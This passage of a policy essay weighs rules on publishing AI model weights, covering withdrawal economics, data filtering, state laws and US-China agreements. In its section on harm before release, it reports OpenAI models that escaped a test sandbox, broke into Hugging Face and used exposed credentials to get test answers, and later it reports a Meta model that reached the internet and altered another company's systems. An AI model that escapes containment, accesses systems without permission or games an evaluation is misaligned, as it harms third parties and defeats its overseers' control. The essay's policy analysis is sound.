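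| Closed, and withdrawn after a month if harmful | 12 × 10 = 120 | 1 × (10 − 50) = −40 | 88 |

The model and the odds are the same in both rows, so the whole difference of 88 units comes from being able to withdraw.

Open weights have added benefits, such as privacy and lower prices, so a published model might bring more than 10 units a month. To match the closed model, it would have to bring about 17.3 units a month, or 73% more, because 12 × 17.3 minus the expected harm of 120 is roughly 88. Nobody can say whether open releases usually achieve this. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy and had to rely on estimates for related things, such as open-source software.

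More generally, the advantage of being able to withdraw a model is p × (T − d) × (h − b), where p is the chance that the model is harmful, T is the number of months people would use it, d is the number of months before the harm is discovered, h is the monthly harm and b is the monthly benefit. If the harm took six months to discover instead of one, the advantage would fall from 88 to 48. If the harm were smaller than the benefit, there would be no advantage, because there would be no reason to withdraw the model.

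The advantage also shrinks if someone else publishes an equivalent model. If that happens after six months, the harm resumes even though the first developer has withdrawn its own model, and the advantage falls to 40. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, so this case is realistic.

The example assumes that the developer would withdraw a harmful model. A company earning a lot of money from the model might dispute the evidence for months, so a government that relies on withdrawal needs the power to order it.

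#### Who gains and who pays

Because much of the harm falls on other countries, a government may permit a release that is bad for the world. In the example, publication brings 120 units of benefit and 120 of expected harm. If the developer's country gets half of the benefit but suffers only a tenth of the harm, it gains 60 − 12 = 48 units, and the rest of the world loses 48. With a closed model, other governments can at least ask the developer to stop serving criminals who target their citizens.

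### Harm before release

A strict release rule does nothing about a model that causes harm while it is still inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. It had made the models less likely to refuse and had left out the filters it uses on its public services, to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

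The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. They escaped it, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke into the company's systems to get them. They also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no purpose behind this except to do well on the test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it still did not know whose models were responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI identified the models as its own five days later.

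OpenAI had never intended to release the prototype, so a rule on publishing weights would not have applied to it. A rule on how developers contain models during testing might have prevented the intrusion. But because OpenAI held the only copies, it was able to deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict researchers' access to it afterward. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking before long, and no company could switch off every copy of such a model.

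Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after closed models had blocked the work. Running the model on its own machines kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check an open-weight model before they need one, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on closed services. A rule strict enough to stop GLM-5.2's release would not have prevented the intrusion and would probably have slowed the investigation.

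Theft is another danger that begins during training, because the weights are worth stealing long before the developer has a product. If a thief posts them online, the result is the same as publication. If the thief keeps them, one criminal group or foreign state has the model, and the public gets none of the benefits of an open release.

### Training is easier to see

Publishing a model takes one person and an internet connection, and a government may learn of it only after the files are public. A large training run is much harder to hide. An NVIDIA H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts. The chipmaker, the electricity company and the owner of the data centre would all know that a large project was under way.

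The size of a training run doesn't always show how dangerous the model is. Kimi K3 probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at writing exploits without training a new base model. A regulator that watched only for the biggest runs could miss both.

Compute is therefore useful for deciding which developers to watch, but someone has to test the finished model to decide whether it is safe to publish, because compute is a poor guide to its safety.

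### What training settles in advance

Even a perfect test before publication would come late. By then the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and will press hard for permission to publish. It may also be unable to fix any problems found, because some of the best protections for an open-weight model have to be built in during training.

One such protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch. All had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and were trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text, while others were trained on text from which the researchers had removed documents related to biological threats.

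The filter had up to two stages. First, a program set aside any document that contained at least two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". These made up about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document set aside. In the milder version, a small AI model then checked those set aside from the final training phase and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

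The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that are not dangerous in themselves but cover biology a weapon-maker might need to know. They had to clean up the test first, because someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the original version by always choosing the longest of the four answers. On a harder version, where the models did not see the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

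#### Trying to put the knowledge back

Safeguards on open weights need to be hard for users to undo. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed certain text from the training data. They then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of that kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and found that the protection still held up well. This was more than ten times as much training as the earlier safeguards could withstand.

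Harmless fine-tuning did not weaken the protection either. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, another safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. This matters because most people who fine-tune a model don't want to make it dangerous.

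#### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When each question came with a summary of the relevant scientific paper, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. A model that can search the web could find some papers itself, although a person could search for them too.

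The attack in the experiment also took fairly little computing power, about 17 hours on two chips per run, and an attacker who could do that could probably keep going for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting the right text would be harder. The public collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost its creators more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. A state could afford to collect it, but many lone attackers could not.

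The models were small and weak by current standards and had no training in following instructions or acting as agents. Multiple-choice questions are also a better measure of a model's knowledge than of its ability to guide someone through laboratory work. The results may not hold for a model the size of Kimi K3, which might infer some of the missing facts from what it does know.

Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Removing enough text to make a model bad at hacking might also make it bad at writing software.

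Even so, the experiments give a government a reason to intervene before training. If it waits until a developer asks to publish, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch to filter the data. Filtering can be useful for closed models too, because a developer could let a filtered model consult a separate database of the removed knowledge only when serving trusted users.

### The case against special rules for release

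#### Marginal risk

Critics of release rules ask how much danger a particular release would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for answering this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It compares a world with the open model to one without it, which already has search engines, textbooks, closed models and criminals. The analyst identifies a specific threat, then works out how serious it was before open models and how well existing defences handled it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and finally states the assumptions behind the analysis.

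For example, an open model can write a convincing fraudulent email that appears to come from a bank, but so could a fraudster with decent English. If sending such emails was never what limited fraud, the model adds little. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on misuse in 2024, they found most of it too incomplete to show how much risk open models added. Tests have improved since then, and Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 against the Firefox browser is closer to the evidence the framework requires.

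The framework rightly requires a comparison, but the result depends on the baseline. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, so the next one can look harmless. Suppose every new release makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, and officials approve each because 10% is a small change. After ten releases, the attack succeeds about 2.6 times as often as it did before the first.

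Comparing an open model with an equally capable closed one can also understate the risk of releasing the open model. Even if both could help with an attack, the closed model's developer can cut the attacker off, so its help is less available to a criminal.

California's SB 53 contains a version of this test that avoids both problems. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer can therefore argue that a textbook already contains the information its model provides, but not that last year's open-weight model already provided it. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not help a developer whose model carries out attacks itself.

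#### Power and research

Release rules could also strengthen the companies that already lead. Buytaert warns that rules that only the largest developers can satisfy will protect them from competition, perhaps without making anyone safer. Other organisations would then depend on a few suppliers whose systems they cannot inspect. Those suppliers can also monitor their customers. Solaiman and colleagues list this surveillance among the drawbacks of using a model through an API, although it also lets the developer catch misuse.

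Restricting release could concentrate power, which is a serious objection to a broad ban. The objection is weaker against a rule that covers only a handful of dangerous models, since everyone could still download the rest. Strict rules on training could also concentrate power, by making it more expensive to enter the market. But a government that restricted only release would leave the leading developers free to build ever stronger models for their own use while everyone else fell behind, so it would also need some check on internal use.

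How much a limit on publishing weights would hinder research depends on where it is set. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering training data changes them, and no plausible limit would stop anyone from publishing models that weak. As a precaution, they withheld the documents they had filtered out. They now want larger and more capable models for the same kind of experiment. A limit low enough to keep those models from outside researchers would slow work that could make open release safer.

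### Where current laws apply

A law can cover developers based on one stage of a model's life and impose duties at another. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers do not need permission to begin training. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The plan must address models that get around the developer's oversight, which is the duty most relevant to the Hugging Face intrusion.

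California requires developers to publish a report on each model they deploy. State lawmakers defined deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Posting the weights and selling access therefore create the same duty, although a developer can later withdraw access but not published weights.

#### New York's two versions

New York first chose a stricter rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage. It also covered some models trained by distillation if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature.

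The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), dropped the ban and largely copied California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a large developer will have to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York. This duty can start earlier than any other in the law, but the statement only covers who owns the company and whom to contact. The maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, down from $30 million in the first version.

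#### Would these laws cover the July intrusion?

The Hugging Face intrusion probably would not count as a "critical safety incident" in California or under New York's new law, even if OpenAI's models were above the size threshold. Most categories require death, injury or damage on a very large scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the intrusion happened outside such a test.

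If a government wants early warning of harm before a model is released, the first RAISE Act's definition of a reportable incident is a better one to copy than the later version. It covered a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, if this was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It also covered the theft or escape of weights, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

#### The laws compared

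The table shows what several laws require at each stage. The EU's duties begin mainly when a developer puts a model on the market.

| Law | Training | Internal use | Publishing weights | Offering a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Size of the run decides who is covered | Large developers assess and report risks | Public report on the model | Same as publishing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same threshold; large developers file a statement first | Similar to California | Similar to California | Same as publishing |
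| First version of the RAISE Act | Similar threshold; some distilled models too | Covered, except for training and testing | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | Same as publishing |
| EU AI Act | Size can trigger a notice to the Commission | Mostly outside the Act before the model reaches the market | Duties, with some exemptions for open source | Duties |
| China's Interim Measures | No duty to get permission | Exempt | Arguably exempt | Security assessment and registration for some services |
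| China's draft export catalogue | Size is one test of what is restricted | No licence needed inside China | Automatic licence if restricted | No licence needed |

Only China's draft would require more of a developer that publishes a permitted model's weights than of one that offers the model online. The only extra requirement is a licence that officials would grant automatically. The American state laws treat the two alike, and the EU is more lenient towards some open releases.

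More American states are following California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois among the states that have enacted such laws, all built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Congress does not appear to have passed it. The power to block models would go further than any state law in force, but it would help with open weights only if officials could use it before publication.

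### Who has to prove what

Özcan and colleagues want a tiered system that lets developers publish a model only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Weaker models would stay open, and the evidence required would rise with a model's capability. A single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense, since even among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times as large as others.

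Buytaert would allow publication unless the government had clear evidence that publication would make a catastrophe much easier to cause and that a ban would help. Like Özcan and colleagues, Buytaert would let a plainly harmless model through and stop a plainly catastrophic one. But when the danger is uncertain, Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to show that the model is safe, while Buytaert would require the government to show that it is dangerous.

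The model in the earlier example is such a case. A 20% chance of serious harm is not clear evidence of danger, so Buytaert's test would probably let the developer publish, for an expected value of 0. Keeping the model closed for the time being is worth 88. Buytaert applies the same test to blocking a closed model, which seems wrong to me because preventing a larger loss should require less evidence. Mistakenly allowing a harmful closed model loses 40 units before officials correct the mistake, while the same mistake about a published model loses 480.

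Buytaert's demand that a ban reduce the danger is harder to dismiss. If an equally capable foreign model is about to appear, keeping this one closed does little to reduce the danger, and users still lose the benefits of open weights. Officials would need to estimate how long the ban would keep the ability out of circulation and weigh that delay against the lost benefits. They could use measurements like AISI's to do this.

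#### Closed first, open later

A developer can first offer a model as a closed service, watch what happens, and publish the weights later if the model seems safe. Suppose publication raises the benefit in the example from 10 units a month to 12. Publishing immediately is then worth 24 units, and keeping the model closed for the whole year is worth 88. If the developer keeps it closed for one month and then publishes only if it is harmless, the expected value is about 106.

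The calculation overstates the benefit of staged release, because a month of closed service shows only what people do with a model whose safeguards work, and criminals with the weights would remove those safeguards. The developer or an outside tester therefore also has to fine-tune the model for harmful uses before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai's two weeks of outside testing before it published GLM-5.3 were a step in this direction, but Z.ai decided for itself how long to wait.

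Someone other than the developer also needs to see the results. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published its Llama 4 weights without any public assessment against its own safety framework. They add that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A tiered system would change very little if each developer chose its own tier.

Testing before release would also influence training. If a developer knows that an independent tester will try to turn its model into a weapons adviser, it has good reason to filter its data before training, because failing the test could mean retraining the model.

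## Which countries would have to agree on a common release rule?

To keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for a year, governments need agreement only from the countries whose developers would otherwise publish it within that year. For the most advanced models, that currently means the United States and China. In a count cited by Hedlin, the United States developed 59 significant AI models in 2025, China developed 35, and France and the United Kingdom developed one each. One strong open-weight model from any other country would end the delay, but no developer outside the United States and China appears to have matched the best Chinese open-weight models lately.

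### How long two countries could delay a release

In the earlier invented example, American developers would publish a capability in January, Chinese developers in June and French developers the next January. Suppose South Korean, Emirati and Canadian developers would follow in May, July and August of that year. As before, the capability becomes public on the earliest date among the countries outside the agreement.

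| Members of the agreement | First release | Total delay | Gain from the newest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | January of the second year, in France | 12 months | – |
| The same and France | May, in South Korea | 16 months | 4 months |
| The same and South Korea | July, in the UAE | 18 months | 2 months |
| The same and the UAE | August, in Canada | 19 months | 1 month |

If defenders need a year to repair their software, two members are enough. If they need 18 months, France and South Korea have to join as well.

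An agreement needs more members over time to keep the same capability closed, because training gets cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 29,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 100 days would take about 3,600 chips after two years and about 450 after four. At $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 450 chips for 100 days costs about $2.7 million. Many companies and universities could afford that, so any agreement could keep a new capability closed only for a while.

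The agreement could change when countries outside it release their models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are building large language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and four do both. If American and Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, many of these projects would need longer to catch up.

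But French developers would also become the only legal source of a leading open-weight model, which could bring them money and researchers. If that moved the French release forward by three months, the two-country agreement would gain nine months instead of 12.

### What would be easy and hard to enforce

Publishing weights is much easier to detect than most treaty violations, because a developer that publishes a model wants people to find it, while a government with a forbidden missile hides it. But the file will have spread before anyone can punish the developer.

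A penalty therefore has to deter release. Suppose publishing a model is worth $200 million to a developer. If the developer publishes openly, it is sure to be fined, so a fine above $200 million should deter it. If it arranges an anonymous leak and officials have only a one in ten chance of tracing the leak back to it, the fine has to exceed $2 billion, which few start-ups could pay.

Requiring approval before publication is safer. China's registration system could support such a requirement, especially if Beijing adds the security review for frontier models that Cheung and Wang describe. The United States has only a voluntary review, which excludes open models. Foreign testers could take part without receiving the weights, as the British and American institutes did when they tested Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. However, the hosting limited which tests they could run.

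#### Whose approval counts

If each government approves its own developers' releases, one mistake by any government is enough to let a harmful model out. In the earlier example, two governments that each erred 10% of the time had a 19% chance of letting one out between them. If both had to approve every release, that chance would fall to 1%, but good releases would also be blocked. If each government has a 60% chance of recognising that a release would do good, both will recognise it only 36% of the time.

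Neither government is likely to give the other a veto over its companies. In the United States, a foreign veto would also be hard to reconcile with the free-speech protections that Vagle proposes for licensing weights. The two governments might more easily accept a published pass mark on a shared test that each would apply to its own developers.

Countries that agree on a common rule could still set the limit in the wrong place. The Wire China warned in July that, without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements may be wrong, and that an open model allowed under a badly set limit will spread worldwide.

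#### Leaks and theft

Requiring approval for a release does not stop someone from stealing the model. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Chinese officials considered making the theft or leak of a Chinese company's model technology an offence under the country's National Security Law. That might deter an employee, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

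If an agreement lengthened the wait for an equally capable open model from months to a year or more, stolen weights would be worth more and theft would be more tempting. The agreement would therefore need security standards for developers as well as a rule on publication.

### What governments have agreed so far

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments said the dialogue's purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

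On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the dialogue matters most for open weights, because a shared approval system would need tests that both governments trust. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

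The incident channel seems to be at an early stage. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A quick warning about an incident could lead the developer of a closed model to shut it down, but if the model's weights were public, the warning would only give the other country some time to protect likely targets.

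Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government is known to have proposed a limit on publishing weights.

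The World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, is a less likely place to negotiate a common release rule. The United States is not a founding member, and many of the founding members hope to get more AI from China.

#### The Wassenaar Arrangement

An older agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, already covers exports of software. Its 42 member countries keep common lists of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses, and each controls exports of the listed items through its own laws. The lists exclude software and technology "in the public domain", meaning anything available without restrictions, other than copyright, on passing it on. Weights published under a permissive licence would therefore normally be outside the controls, as they are under American law.

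The members could make an exception for weights, but they decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, could block it. China, which publishes most of the strongest open-weight models, is not a member, so the exception would not apply to it.

Changing the lists can also go wrong. In 2013 the members added some of the software used to create and control hacking tools. Security researchers complained that the wording covered their ordinary work on software flaws, and in 2017 the members exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks. That correction took four years, and open models currently trail closed ones by far less time than that.

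### Proposals for a treaty

No published treaty draft seems to deal mainly with releasing weights. Most proposals restrict training or chips and would affect publication indirectly.

The strictest proposal would stop the training of new frontier models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law and China's draft, and monitor large collections of chips. Because no new frontier models could be trained, none could be released, whether open or closed. Gomes' proposal for safeguards in chips, overseen by an international inspectorate, would also depend on control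 of hardware.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce a common standard for AI regulation. An international body would certify countries whose regulation met the standard, and members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. If the standard required approval before publication, a country that tried to profit from a lenient release rule would risk its exports.

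Hedlin wants the United States and China to agree eventually on safety standards for open-weight models, and thinks this would be easier if both countries published frontier ones. Their commitments would then be comparable, whereas an American proposal that restricted only Chinese models could look like a pretext for holding back China's industry. But American developers would first have to publish more of the models that the agreement is meant to control. Hedlin also suggests that the United States share methods for making open models safer, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This sharing could begin without an agreement.

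### MacCarthy's market rule

MacCarthy's plan would make access to the American market depend on a safety review, for both open and closed models. Congress could pass it as an ordinary law, so it would not need a treaty at first.

MacCarthy argues that publishing a model does not make it safer. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt the planned open version, Muse Spark 1.2, from the tests that the closed one should face.

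Critics object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. The reply is weak, because a closed developer can stop offering fine-tuning or ban the customer. Testing open models with their safeguards removed would be better. One law could then cover both kinds of model, but open models would have to pass a harder test.

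The American law could become part of an international agreement if China adopted a similar one. If each government accepted the other's test results, a developer would need to pass only once to sell in both countries. One that published a model without passing would lose both markets, which Alibaba could hardly afford. A developer with no paying customers in either country would lose little, so the two governments would still need the power to stop their own developers from publishing.

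### The countries left out

An agreement between the United States and China would also determine what people in every other country could download. Some of those countries would welcome a delay in new releases, since their hospitals and power companies are poorly defended. Others rely on open-weight models and would lose access to new ones under a rule they had no part in making.

They may lose some access even without an agreement. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri treats China's draft export controls as a sign that Beijing might be moving away from its long-standing support for open-weight models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026), Fedasiuk thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

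Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the analyst Saif Khan, at a panel after the June order against Anthropic, predicted that much of the world would "at least on the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models" to American frontier ones. If an agreement closed the strongest Chinese models too, countries without frontier developers could get the newest capabilities only through services that Washington or Beijing could withdraw.

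Open weights do not make them fully independent either. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically, it will replace one dependency with another.

The excluded countries could also undermine the agreement. The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 limited chip exports to a middle tier of countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the rule's exemption for published weights gave those countries an incentive to develop open-source AI as an "escape hatch". An American-Chinese agreement could likewise give other governments a reason to fund a developer that would publish its weights, and the first release outside the agreement would then come sooner. Washington could slow such a developer by denying it chips, but this would strengthen the complaint that two powers were keeping the technology for themselves.

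The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with a similar complaint. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, countries were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

The United States and China could keep publishing the weights of models below the agreed limit and guarantee other countries access to the closed models above it. They could also let those countries help write the tests. The most valuable promise might be an expiry date on each restriction, after which developers could publish the model unless new tests showed it was still too dangerous. If a third country's developers would catch up within about a year anyway, the two countries would give up little by promising this.
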